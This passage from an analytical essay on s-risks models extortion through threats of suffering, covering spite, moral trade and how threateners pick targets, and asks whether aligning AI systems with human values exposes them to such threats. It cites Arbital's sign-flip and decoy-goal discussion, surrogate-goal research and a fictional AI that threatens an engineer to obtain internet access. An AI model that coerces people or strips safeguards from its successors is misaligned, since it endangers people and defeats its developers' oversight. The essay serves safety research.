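The formula also allows α to be negative, in which case harm to Bob benefits Alice. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". A terminal preference is a preference for something as an end in itself. Spite in this sense differs from sadism, because a sadist who enjoys animals' pain would hurt them even if Bob did not exist, while a spiteful Alice would lose interest in hurting them if Bob stopped caring about them.

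Suppose α is −0.1, so that Alice values each dollar of harm to Bob at ten cents. Hurting 200 animals costs her $500 and gives her $1,000 worth of satisfaction, so she gains $500. *t* is then no longer meaningful, because there is no net cost to divide by. Carrying out the threat becomes worthwhile for its own sake once her spite exceeds *K*/*H*, which is 5% for $10,000 of harm. If *K* stays at $500, it is only 0.05% for $1,000,000 of harm, so very weak spite could be enough.

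Alice then needs no contract or reputation to make Bob believe her, and her demand becomes a price for holding back. If we ignore any pleasure she takes in seeing him pay, she won't hold back for less than $500, and he would pay up to $10,000 to stop her. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $5,250, compared with $4,750 when she was indifferent.

Spite also creates a difference between two definitions of extortion that otherwise agree. The first compares the outcome with what Alice would do if she weren't trying to influence Bob. She would hurt the animals anyway, so his payment leaves both of them better off and looks like a trade. The second compares it with what would happen if she left him alone, which makes her threat extortion. The second definition fits ordinary judgement better, because people don't find a protection racket more respectable when the racketeer enjoys breaking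 windows.

But Bob couldn't trust a spiteful Alice to hold back once he had paid, just as he couldn't if the button earned her money. She does better as an extortionist if her spite is slightly too weak for her to act on. With α at −0.04, carrying out the threat costs her $100, so *t* is 100, and she still prefers to leave the animals alone once he has paid. She does better still if she is spiteful only towards people who refuse her, because she would then want to carry out the threat after a refusal but not after a payment. The definition that Macé and colleagues use allows for this kind of spite, which resembles the genuine vengefulness that Schelling thought made threats believable.

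Indifference is probably much more common than spite, but in people the two may go together. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* quotes Moshagen and colleagues (2018), who trace various "dark" personality traits to one general tendency. People who have it pursue their own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others". If that is right, indifferent people are more likely than average to be spiteful. The commenter suggests that AI systems might show a similar pattern, but a correlation among human traits is weak evidence for that.

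### The same gap also makes trade possible

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this otherwise, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade that relies on differences in the parties' moral views. Paul loses little by giving up meat because he is indifferent to animals and only slightly prefers eating meat. Because of the same indifference, he would also lose little by threatening to harm animals.

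Suppose Alice, who is indifferent to hens' suffering, already keeps 200 of them in cramped cages. Giving them more room would cost her $500 and be worth $10,000 to Bob. If Bob paid her to do it and they split the $9,500 gain equally, each would be $4,750 better off. In Nash's model, Alice would also gain $4,750 by threatening Bob, but he would lose that amount instead of gaining it.

Shared concern affects trade and threats differently. If Alice has a tenth of Bob's concern, she values better cages at $1,000, which is more than they cost, so she will improve them even if Bob pays her nothing. They no longer have a reason to trade, but Bob still gets the better cages he would have paid for.

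Pelc makes this argument more generally. People can benefit from having different tastes in ordinary goods. If one person prefers raspberries and another prefers blueberries, they can swap instead of competing for the same fruit. But a person with moral views about how others behave would be best off if everybody shared them, even if people could make every possible moral trade without friction. In Pelc's ideal case, each person cares about a different issue and they all trade perfectly, yet they do only as well as a population in full agreement.

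This applies to Bob, who would rather have Alice agree with him than pay her, but not to Alice if all she wants is money. Ord also counts "mixed" trades as moral trades. In these, one party acts on moral grounds and the other is paid, so the paid party has no reason to want moral agreement. If Bob stopped caring about hens, Alice would lose both a customer and someone she could threaten.

### Small differences and direct opposition

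A bigger difference in values does not always mean more trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. They call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

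By contrast, they describe Annie and Bob, who both think worship is very important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values are closer to Bob's than to Claudia's, but she has more to gain by trading with Claudia, because no act of worship would satisfy both her and Bob. They also expect little trade between people who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and want to use all their resources for one very specific purpose.

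Annie and Bob have little to trade, but they may still be able to threaten each other. If both hate suffering, neither can threaten to cause it without risking an outcome they hate themselves. But Annie may be willing or even glad to smash Bob's shrine, so she can exploit this one difference even though their views are similar overall.

People who want opposite things can still trade if they also agree about something else. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They realise that their gifts would cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such deals harder to find, because people's religious, cultural and moral views increasingly line up with their party. This leaves fewer issues that matter a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other.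 Direct opposition is also closer to a negative α, since what hurts one side may please the other.

In Pelc's formal model, a Democrat and a Republican each have $100 to give to their own party or to public parks. Each considers a dollar for the other party exactly as bad as a dollar for their own is good, so if both give to their parties, the gifts cancel out. If they make a deal to give to parks instead and both keep it, each gains whatever $200 for parks is worth to them. This gain doesn't depend on how partisan they are, although Pelc infers that stronger partisans should find the deal less attractive. In his equations, stronger partisanship instead increases the temptation to agree to the deal and then give to the party anyway.

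He also surveyed 2,244 Americans in 2024 about deals like this one. Of those asked about party donations, 86.2% said they would accept, as did 73% of those asked about donations to groups for or against abortion rights. People with stronger views were less willing. Of the specific objections he listed, the most common in both groups was that the other person might not keep the bargain. The survey is evidence that people would trade with their opponents, though the money was imaginary. It doesn't show that they would choose trade if extortion were also available, because nobody could make a threat.

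### What makes the difference

If Alice has no hens to treat better, she can still buy some in order to be paid. Ord recognizes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might similarly start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers made things worse. But buyers would then have to refuse even when paying would help animals that already exist. Once Alice has bought her hens, Bob may still do better by paying. And if Alice came to him with a demand, stopping his own offers wouldn't help him.

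Real bargains over nature show how little may separate a trade from a threat. In 1987 the group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. A government could exploit outsiders' greater concern for nature by threatening to clear forest that it had no other reason to clear. As with Alice's hens, outsiders can't easily tell what it would have done without payment. Ord calls this a problem of "counterfactual trust" and thinks contract law can't solve it.

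The appeal of threats also depends on how much harm or good the same money can do. The version of the Forethought essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) has a footnote arguing that a threatener generally gets more leverage at the same cost by threatening harm than by withholding a benefit. Suppose $500 would let Alice do Bob $10,000 of harm but only $2,000 of good. If they split the gains from a deal equally, she would get $750 from trade and $4,750 from extortion. She would prefer to threaten him unless she risked punishment or couldn't commit to carrying out the threat.

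Better contracts wouldn't necessarily change that. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make agreements that nobody can break, which would remove one of the main obstacles to moral trade. But Alice could use the same technology to bind herself to a threat. The result would depend partly on which commitments the law allowed. According to another footnote in MacAskill's collection, legal systems already punish many threats, but none so far draws the line to rule out all threats to destroy something of value. The footnote suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw, because a person can legally ask for money by saying that a refusal would make him sad, even if that distresses the person he asks.

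Trade can also discourage threats by giving the threatener something to lose. Suppose Alice earns $4,750 a year from Bob by treating her hens well, and he would stop dealing with her if she threatened him. A single extortion payment of $4,750 would make up for only one year's lost business, so if she expected him to remain a customer for ten years, she would lose far more than she gained by threatening him. A threatener with nothing that Bob wants to buy does not have this reason to hold back.

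## Which harms and which targets would a threatener choose?

Suppose Alice has $500 to spend on a threat. She could smash a shrine, which would horrify Annie but not Bob, or mistreat 200 animals, which Bob would pay $10,000 to prevent and Annie perhaps $200. The threat ratio of each act depends on whom she threatens with it, so she has to choose the harm and the target together, looking for a harm that the target minds far more than she does.

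*Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that extortionists will target whoever they judge most vulnerable, though they can be wrong. Baumann notes elsewhere that the choice of threat depends on what the threatener believes about the target's values. If Alice wrongly thinks that Bob loves the shrine, she will threaten it and get nothing.

### Why suffering can fit

Most harms make poor threats, because the target doesn't mind them enough or the threatener would mind them too. Nobody would pay Alice much not to paint a rock. Everyone in her town would pay her not to burn the town down, but she lives there too. Suffering makes a better threat because many possible agents would be indifferent to it, while many others mind it strongly even when the victims are strangers.

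Saba Bazargan (2014), in *Moral Coercion*, describes a villain who will kill fifty innocent hostages unless you kill an innocent person she holds a grudge against. You may never have met the hostages, but the threat can work as long as you are unwilling to let them die. It would not work on someone who didn't care. Some protests work in a similar way. *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* discusses activists who put themselves where they might be injured or killed if the target carries on with business. They seem to exploit "the targets' tendency to be moral", so the tactic would fail against a company that didn't mind hurting them.

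A threatener can also choose how much suffering to threaten. Alice can smash a shrine only once, but she can threaten to harm 200 animals or 20,000. Whether the larger number helps her depends on how Bob's concern grows with the number of animals.

### Bounded and proportional concern

Bob's concern is proportional if doubling the number of victims always makes the outcome twice as bad for him. It is bounded if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can get for him, however many victims Alice adds.

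Bob has only $10,000, so the amount he would pay is a poor measure of very large harms. At $50 each, a million animals should count for $50 million. We can instead measure the harm by how much he would pay to avoid a small risk of it. If he would give up his whole $10,000 to remove a 1-in-5,000 chance that Alice mistreats a million animals, then he treats that harm as being as bad as losing $50 million. In this sense, *H* has no ceiling for an agent with proportional concern.

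A bigger threat can make Bob pay even when he thinks Alice is less likely to carry it out, though it can't get her more money than he has. He pays when he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is above *D*/*H*, a condition that also appears in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). If Alice demands $5,000 and threatens to hurt 200 animals, Bob pays only if he thinks she is more than 50% likely to do it. If she threatens to hurt a million, he pays if he thinks the chance is above 0.01%.

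Alice could afford to mistreat 4,000 animals, which at $2.50 each would use up all of her own $10,000. Bob would value this harm at $200,000, so he would hand over everything he has unless he thought she was less than 5% likely to carry out the threat. If she again treats every level of belief on his part as equally likely, demanding his whole $10,000 earns her $9,000 on average, compared with $2,256 for her best demand with 200 animals. But if Bob's concern stops growing at 200 animals, the other 3,800 add $9,500 to her cost of carrying out the threat without making the harm any worse for Bob, and no demand is profitable.

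The best size for a threat therefore depends on the target. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* leaves this question open. If Bob's concern is proportional to the amount of suffering, only Alice's means and credibility limit how much she threatens. Both limits are serious in the case of the animals, since Bob may doubt that she would ruin herself to spite him, and she has nothing left to stake on a promise to do it. These limits might not apply to threats involving minds that run on computers, if extra minds cost very little.

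Concern can also grow without limit but more slowly than the number of victims. If Bob's concern grew with the square root of that number, 4,000 animals would be about 4.5 times as bad for him as 200, while costing Alice 20 times as much, so the threat ratio would fall from 20 to about 4.5.

An agent with proportional concern is also protected because it can usually spend its money on the same cause elsewhere. Suppose a charity can spare an animal from mistreatment for $10. Bob should then pay Alice no more than $10 per animal, because otherwise he could spare more animals by giving to the charity. That cuts the harm in the original threat from $10,000 to $2,000, and the threat ratio from 20 to 4. In general, threatening such an agent is profitable only if causing suffering is cheaper than preventing it. Bob would lose this protection if there were little suffering left to prevent.

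In a well-known extreme case of proportional concern, a stranger demands $5 and claims that otherwise he will use powers from outside our world to make an enormous number of people suffer. *Pascal's Mugging* explains why the threat's very low probability may not be enough reason to dismiss it. Formal versions of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, usually measure simplicity by the length of a computer program and ignore how long the program runs. A short program can describe a gigantic number. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, for example, the five characters 3^^^3 stand for a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. The stranger can therefore raise the stakes much faster than the added complexity lowers the probability.

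Alice gains nothing by threatening more animals if Bob lowers his estimate of the threat's probability at least in proportion, for example by halving it whenever she doubles the number. This is reasonable when he has some idea of her resources, because he can work out how many animals she could buy or how many minds her computers could run. He can't do the same for the stranger, whose supposed powers he has no way to check.

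*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives a different response. Its author's concern grows more slowly than the number of people affected, so the stranger's huge number is uninteresting. The stranger could instead threaten a huge loss measured in the target's own utility, but such a loss may be impossible if the target's concern is bounded.

### What makes a target attractive

A target is more attractive if it has something the threatener wants, if the threatener knows what the target values and expects it to comply, and if few powerful agents share the threatened value.

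The threatener may want something other than money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a fictional AI system that wants internet access and threatens Bob, an engineer who can provide it. When the threatener wants money, the target's wealth matters most if the target's concern is proportional to the amount of suffering. If Bob had $100,000, threatening 4,000 animals could earn Alice about $45,000 on average instead of $9,000. But if no amount of animal suffering were worse to Bob than losing $10,000, his extra money would make no difference to her.

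Alice also has to find out what Bob minds. Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one of the main ways to do this is to watch what an agent does. If Bob gives a tenth of his income to animal charities every year, his concern for animals is hard to doubt. People who act on their values are therefore easier to target than people who only talk about them, unless they can keep their actions secret.

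*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who can only estimate how vulnerable each of two goals is. Vulnerability can include how much the target cares, what resources the threat would require, and whether third parties would punish it. The threatener doesn't always choose the goal with the higher average estimate. In one version, her utility is 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the vulnerability, so she loses a lot if *x* turns out to be near zero and gains little if it is very high. If the logarithm of her estimate follows a bell curve with mean *µ* and variance *σ*², she picks the goal with the higher *µ* − *σ*²/2, so uncertainty about a goal makes her less likely to choose it.

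Alice is in this position once she has fixed her demand. If she demands $1,000 and carrying out the threat costs her $500, her average profit is 1,000 − 1,500,000/*H*, where *H* is what the harm is worth to Bob in dollars. She makes $850 on average if she knows that *H* is $10,000. If *H* is equally likely to be $2,000 or $20,000, its average is higher, at $11,000, but her average profit falls to about $588. The gap narrows if she chooses the best demand for each harm, which gives her $2,256 from the known harm and $2,127 from the uncertain one. With other utility functions in Baumann's model, the threatener prefers the goal whose vulnerability is uncertain, because she gains a great deal if it turns out to be very vulnerable.

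Someone who has publicly promised never to give in would lose credibility by doing so, so a threatener may look for an easier target. Baumann also mentions targets who can pretend to give in and then secretly sabotage what the threatener wanted, which makes them less attractive than targets whose compliance the threatener can verify. Someone who hates suffering may be easier to threaten because they can hardly retaliate by causing it. Forethought similarly suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

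A very attractive target might draw several extortionists at once, each trying to make a larger threat than the others, which Baumann calls a "threat auction". Bob could meet two demands of $4,750 but not three, so a third demand would make it more likely that somebody carries out a threat. But having many threateners would also give Bob less reason to pay any of them, and Baumann tentatively concludes that such auctions wouldn't work very well.

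The table below compares four kinds of target. An agent with rare values can have either bounded or proportional concern.

| Target | Threat most likely to work | Effect of making it larger | Who else would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish agent | Harm to its own body, money or reputation | Stops helping once the agent has nothing left to lose | Most people, since they could face the same threat |
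| An agent with bounded concern | Just enough suffering to reach its limit | Raises the execution cost but not the harm | Other people who mind that much suffering |
| An agent with proportional concern | As much suffering as the threatener can credibly afford | Keeps adding to the harm | Many people, but no more strongly than they would object to a smaller threat |
| An agent with rare values | Something that it minds and others ignore | Depends on whether its concern is bounded | Hardly anyone, except people who object to extortion itself |

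### Shared values and powerful allies

If Alice threatened to torture cats, Bob could probably count on help from the police and most of his neighbours, but he might get none if she threatened minds running on her computer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the overlap between a target's values and those of powerful agents matters, as well as the number of people who share the target's values. Powerful allies can retaliate, which adds to the execution cost. They might even agree in advance to treat a threat against one of them as a threat against all.

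People with rare values can still get help from those who disapprove of extortion in general. Baumann considers this disapproval particularly valuable because it may lead people to punish the threatener even if they don't care about the victims. A law against all extortion would protect Bob even if everyone else thought his concern for computer-run minds was silly.

But a widely shared value is also more useful to threaten. A death threat affects every relative who loves the victim, and Baumann observes that threatening a whole family at once may work better or worse than threatening one person. He leaves open whether it is safer to care about something common or rare. Threateners would target a rare goal less often, but the agents who share a widespread goal may be powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

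For the same reason, he sees deterrence as at most a weak argument for persuading others to adopt one's values. More converts mean more possible allies, but they also make extortionists more likely to threaten those values. The danger may be greatest when enough people share a value to make threatening it worthwhile, but they are still too weak to punish extortionists.

Baumann explores this by splitting one target into ten. Instead of destroying $10,000 of Bob's money, Alice's button destroys $1,000 from each of ten people. Suppose she can also attack them one at a time, at a cost of $50 each. If none of them can punish her alone and they don't help each other, the threat ratio is still 20, and she can extort them separately. But if an attack on one person leads all ten to retaliate and cost her $2,000, she risks $2,050 to threaten $1,000 of harm, and the ratio falls to about 0.5. If Bob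 were the only target and could retaliate just as strongly, the ratio would be 4. Splitting the target therefore protects the ten people only if they retaliate together.

Alice might instead target all ten people at once by threatening 200 animals whose suffering each person would pay $1,000 to prevent. She demands $475 from each and says that she will hurt the animals unless everyone pays. Suppose each person is 90% sure that any given one of the others will pay. The chance that all nine others pay is then only about 39%. A 39% chance of preventing the harm is worth about $390 to each person, which is less than the $475 demanded, so each does better to refuse. If Alice were willing to accept fewer than ten payments, each person could hope that the others would cover the demand. Baumann calls this an incentive to "freeride", and it could make the whole group harder to extort.

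She might get round the problem by promising to return the money unless all ten paid. If they trusted her to keep that promise, none of them would risk anything by agreeing. Baumann is not confident that splitting up works, and he thinks joining together could be better. Individual humans can't split themselves, but groups with similar values might be able to, and so might advanced AI systems.

### Would ordinary threats be cheaper?

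*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that threats to simulate suffering wouldn't work on most people. If someone told the president of the United States that 10^50 simulated beings would be tortured unless he obeyed, he would think the person was crazy and ignore the threat. He would worry much more about a threat to an identifiable American whose fate could affect his chances of re-election. The post adds that anyone willing to torture simulated beings would also be willing to threaten a reader's family, career or funding, and that these threats take fewer resources and work better, even on readers who care about simulated beings.

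This argument is convincing when applied to most people alive today. Forethought describes cosmic-scale values as very unusual at present and estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year. Even the AI system in Baumann's fictional scenario threatens to kill the engineer rather than threatening simulated minds.

The objection can also hold for an agent with proportional concern. If Alice could make Bob hand over everything by threatening to break his arm, she would not need to threaten 4,000 animals. But ordinary threats require access to the target or people close to him, and they are crimes that most people want punished. Their force is also limited by how much the target minds harm to himself and those people. Someone who gave a stranger's pain the same weight as his own would mind 4,000 broken arms 4,000 times as much as one. Some targets,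 such as an AI system that manages a fund, may also have no body, family or career to threaten.

The case for worrying about suffering in particular therefore depends on how many agents will have proportional concern and how much they will own. Forethought gives two reasons why such preferences could become more common. People may adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI, or may become so rich that they have little left to want except things they can never get enough of. But many of these preferences would have nothing to do with suffering. Someone might want ever more galaxies, or endless shrines to himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will make up about ten times as large a share of people with roughly proportional preferences as of the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still be only 1 in 100 of this group.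 A threatener would do better to threaten the other 99 with the loss of their galaxies or shrines.

Experiments could show whether any existing agents respond to threats in this way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that are meant to respond to a threat to burn money just as they would to a threat to hurt the person they represent. A similar experiment could hold the demand and the threatener's credibility fixed, vary the number of simulated victims, and measure whether the agent gives in more often as the number rises. If the rate stopped rising after the first few victims, the agent's concern would be bounded in practice, whatever it had been told to value.

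*Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how much of the expected damage would come from threats against humans and how much from threats against AI systems. An experimenter could study threateners' choices by giving an agent a fixed budget and a choice of targets and harms, then recording how often it threatened suffering when an ordinary threat would have used the same amount of the budget.

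## Does giving an AI system some human values make it a target?

An AI system that manages a fund has money to hand over but no body that Alice could injure. Whether she could extort it by threatening to cause suffering depends on its values. AI alignment is the work of giving such systems the goals people intend them to have. A partially aligned system has some human values but not others, or has them in the wrong proportions.

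Suppose a system controls Bob's $10,000, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a goal unrelated to human values. Alice threatens to mistreat 200 animals unless the system pays her. It would give up nothing to spare them, so the harm *H* is zero and no demand can succeed. If its developers had given it Bob's concern for animals instead, *H* would be $10,000, and Alice could extort the system as easily as she could extort Bob.

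Alignment can make an AI system a target for extortion, because a threat to cause suffering works only on an agent that minds suffering. But extortion also requires another powerful agent that can cause suffering, doesn't much mind doing so, and wants something the system has. The table shows how the risk of extortion depends on the values and power of the two agents.

| Threatener | Target | If both are powerful | If the target dominates every other agent |
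|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to suffering | Indifferent | Threats of suffering are useless, so threats aim at resources | Nobody can threaten it, but it may cause suffering as a side effect |
| Indifferent | Minds suffering | Suffering is a cheap and effective threat | Nobody can threaten it, and it has a reason to prevent suffering |
| Minds suffering | Indifferent | Threats of suffering are useless, and the target could turn round and extort the threatener | Nobody can threaten it, and nobody can stop it from causing suffering as a side effect |
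| Minds suffering | Minds suffering | Carrying out the threat would hurt both, so threats aim at things they disagree about | Nobody can threaten it, and it has a reason to prevent suffering |

A single dominant AI system that minded suffering would be safe from extortion, unless it later met a rival from another civilisation. But such dominance would concentrate power, which Forethought lists among the obstacles to a very good future because the correct moral views are less likely to be represented when only a few people hold power.

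If Alice threatened to run simulations of suffering minds, the target would also have to believe that simulations can suffer. To convince the target, she might have to solve the problem of consciousness. She could avoid this difficulty by threatening to make living people or animals suffer instead.

People mind suffering whether or not any AI system does. If Bob keeps control of his money and uses software that cares about nothing, Alice can still threaten Bob. Alignment adds a target where there would otherwise be none only if, without it, an indifferent system would control the money and people would have nothing left to give. Alignment therefore looks most like a source of danger when we compare it with a future in which humans have lost control or died out.

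### A debate about AI safety and s-risks

Michael St Jules (2021) made that comparison in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggested that some futures in which AI kills everyone would contain no astronomical suffering. A single AI system that took over might have no interest in suffering, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also have no dealings with anyone who cared about suffering, which would rule out s-risks from conflict. Safety research could therefore make some s-risks more likely by making extinction less likely.

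One user, ofer, answered that an AI system with arbitrary goals and an arbitrary way of dealing with other agents also seems very dangerous. Its goals might be much harder to satisfy than human ones, for example. ofer also warned that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety are probably biased towards thinking their work does good.

The longest exchange was with Steven Byrnes, a researcher who noted that he had a conflict of interest. He thought developers were very unlikely to build a powerful system with a random goal, even if nobody worked on safety, because everyone wants their AI to do what they intend and the obvious techniques are good enough to produce a goal that resembles the intended one in a distorted way. Safety research is needed to get from the distorted goal to the intended one, and he thought this step would reduce both s-risks and the risk of extinction. He cautioned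 that his view depended on the type of AI he expected. Researchers who expect other designs think a system could end up with a goal such as an entirely white field of view.

St Jules saw these outcomes as part of a continuum from random goals to intended ones, with safety research making systems more likely to fall near the intended end. He asked why, if moving away from random goals increases s-risks, moving closer to the intended goal would not also increase them. At every point on the continuum, a system with more human values might create more sentient beings and be at greater risk from conflict with others.

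Byrnes replied with an analogy to darts. The bullseye is a future of peace and prosperity, and it scores very well. Some other areas of the board have very negative scores, because a goal that resembles the intended one could involve suffering minds. A dart that misses the board scores zero, since an AI that fills the universe with paperclips has no reason to make anything that suffers. Byrnes expects nearly every dart to hit the board anyway, so better aim should help. It could do harm if most darts were missing the board, because more of them would then land in the bad areas.

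The dart analogy fits a world with one AI system better than a world with several, because each dart's score depends only on where it lands, which represents the system's own values. Extortion also depends on the other players. Even a bullseye, meaning a system with exactly the right values, could lead to a bad outcome if that system faced a threatener with none of those values.

Byrnes conceded much of this later in the discussion. He distinguished AI safety in general from "ambitious value alignment", which tries to give an AI system the whole of human values. He agreed that an ambitiously aligned system would bring two sources of s-risk that other types of system would not: an error that reverses its goal, and "threats from other AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Byrnes first doubted that anyone was still pursuing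 ambitious alignment, then said this was an overstatement. He also said that safety research might end up recommending against ambitious alignment.

St Jules still worried that research on how machines could learn human values might help someone build an ambitiously aligned system, whatever safety researchers recommended. He and Byrnes agreed that some safety research is harmless on any plausible view and some is not, but Byrnes thought most technical work was harmless in this sense, while St Jules thought very little of it was.

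### It matters who else is aligned

St Jules's continuum describes one system at a time, but its exposure to extortion depends on how far its values are from the threatener's. Let β be the system's concern for animals as a fraction of Bob's, and let γ be the threatener's concern, also as a fraction of Bob's. (The shared concern α used earlier compares the threatener with the target directly, so here it equals γ/β.) Threatening 200 animals does the system $10,000 × β of harm and costs the threatener $500 + $10,000 × γ to carry out. The threat ratio is therefore

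*t* = β/(0.05 + γ)

It exceeds 1 only if β is more than 0.05 above γ. In Nash's model, the payment depends only on the gap between β and γ:

| System's concern (β) | Threatener's concern (γ) | *t* | Payment in Nash's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | $2,250 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | $4,750 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | $2,250 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | None |

The first three rows support St Jules. If the threatener is indifferent, each step towards Bob's values makes the system easier to exploit, and a fully aligned system is the most exposed. The last two rows show that if the same research makes the threatener care too, the payment falls, and it disappears once the two care almost equally.

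A safety technique could therefore protect every developer's system if they all adopted it, but expose a careful developer's system to extortion by the others if only that developer used it. How many developers adopt a technique depends partly on how expensive it is and whether its inventors share it. In the model, however, alignment always means acquiring Bob's values. An AI system perfectly aligned with Alice would care about animals no more than she does, and it would be free to threaten them on her behalf.

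### Near misses

Byrnes's other danger, a reversed goal, is an example of a "near miss", in which developers get a system's goal almost right and the remaining error causes suffering. Brian Tomasik describes two versions on his website Reducing Suffering. In "SignFlip", which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI system contains a perfect description of what humanity values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the system works to bring about everything people hate. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask a system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong and it produces minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects the second system to cause far less suffering with the same resources, because suffering isn't its goal.

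Unlike a near miss, extortion requires an enemy and can happen without a mistake. Tomasik mentions error-correcting memory and independent checks of the system's goal as safeguards against a flipped sign, but neither would stop Alice. A system that dominated the world would be safe from her but could still have the wrong goal.

The two risks also change differently as alignment improves. Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a hump. It is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, because the system's goal is then nowhere near human values, and it is zero again if alignment is perfect. He doesn't know which side of the peak we are on. But the risk of extortion remains even when alignment is perfect, as long as a powerful and indifferent agent exists.

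Tomasik roughly calculates how dangerous it could be to teach an AI system to oppose suffering. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that it could contain. A system that opposes suffering could then eliminate at most that millionth, but a system that promotes suffering because of a flipped sign in its goal would produce the maximum. If teaching the system this value carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of a flipped sign, it would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good among people who can research such problems, but he is less sure about trying to specify it in an AI system.

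He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. A system that misunderstood happiness might still know enough about human values to avoid the most extreme agony. A paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition, and might simulate animals in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. This is also a problem for Byrnes's analogy, in which a dart that misses the board scores zero, because an indifferent system can still cause a great deal of suffering even though it can't be extorted with it.

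One of Tomasik's real-world examples of a near miss looks more like exploitation. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. Tomasik quotes Actman (2017), who reports that this has become a business in which traders often trap animals, keep them in appalling conditions, sell them for release and trap them again. The traders harm animals because people will pay to free them, just as Alice bought hens only because Bob would pay to help them. The buyers' goal isn't slightly wrong, as it would be in a near miss, and the traders don't need to make threats because the buyers are already willing to pay.

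### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a design principle that addresses both near misses and extortion. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines a hyperexistential risk as an AGI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky's principle is that an AGI's design should be so different from any design with such an outcome that no small error could turn one into the other.

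Suppose a system contains an exact description *V* of human values. One small change, the flipped sign in Tomasik's example, would make it maximise −*V* instead. The article also mentions extortion. If the system cares about *V* and is not immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to cause the worst outcome by human standards. This makes it more likely that somebody will bring that outcome about.

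The article considers giving the system a decoy, which is also how surrogate goals work. Its developers could add a term *W* that rates a meaningless string of characters written on a piece of paper as the worst possible outcome. A system with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper, and an extortionist would threaten to print them. The article rejects this version because the system could reason as its developers do. It would realise that people have a reason to print the string only because *W* rates it so badly, so it would leave *W* out of any successor it built.

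Arbital recommends a more limited system that carries out particular tasks without representing all human values, especially those that identify fates worse than death. The system would avoid any effect its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people could label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad", so it would have no information about which was worse.

Using one label would change what an extortionist threatened more than it would reduce her power. Suppose a system would pay $50 to save an animal from either death or torture. If torturing an animal costs Alice $2.50 and killing it costs $1, the threat ratio is 20 for torture and 50 for killing. So Alice would threaten to kill, and the system would be at least as easy to extort as before. Someone worried about s-risks would still see this as a large improvement, since a threat that went wrong would leave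 the animals dead instead of in agony.

Limiting the system's effects could protect it more completely. A system that avoids causing harm itself, but has no goal of stopping others from causing it, has no reason to pay Alice anything, because she would be the one hurting the animals. However, such a system wouldn't protect animals or people from anyone else either, unless its operators told it to.

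Readers of the article raised two other problems. One pointed out that a system which treats death and worse fates alike would have no preference between them, and would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another could not see how a system could learn what people value without learning as much about what they dislike, since valuing freedom from pain means preferring it to pain. This problem is harder to avoid with today's language models, because they learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of suffering. But a system can understand that people hate torture without minding it itself, and so have no reason to give anything up to prevent it.

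### Which missing values matter?

The effect of giving a system only some human values depends on which ones are missing. A system might mind suffering as much as Bob does but have no sense of how to deal with threats. It would consider each demand separately and give in whenever that seemed better than having the threat carried out, without taking into account the further demands that giving in invites.

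Suppose another system wants money, land and energy but doesn't mind suffering. Nobody can extort it by threatening animals, but its lack of compassion makes it more willing to exploit others with such threats. It might find the first system an ideal target, because that system cares about suffering but lacks the judgement that would make it harder to exploit. Developers who try to remove both dangers by making systems more human could make things worse if they teach a system compassion long before judgement.

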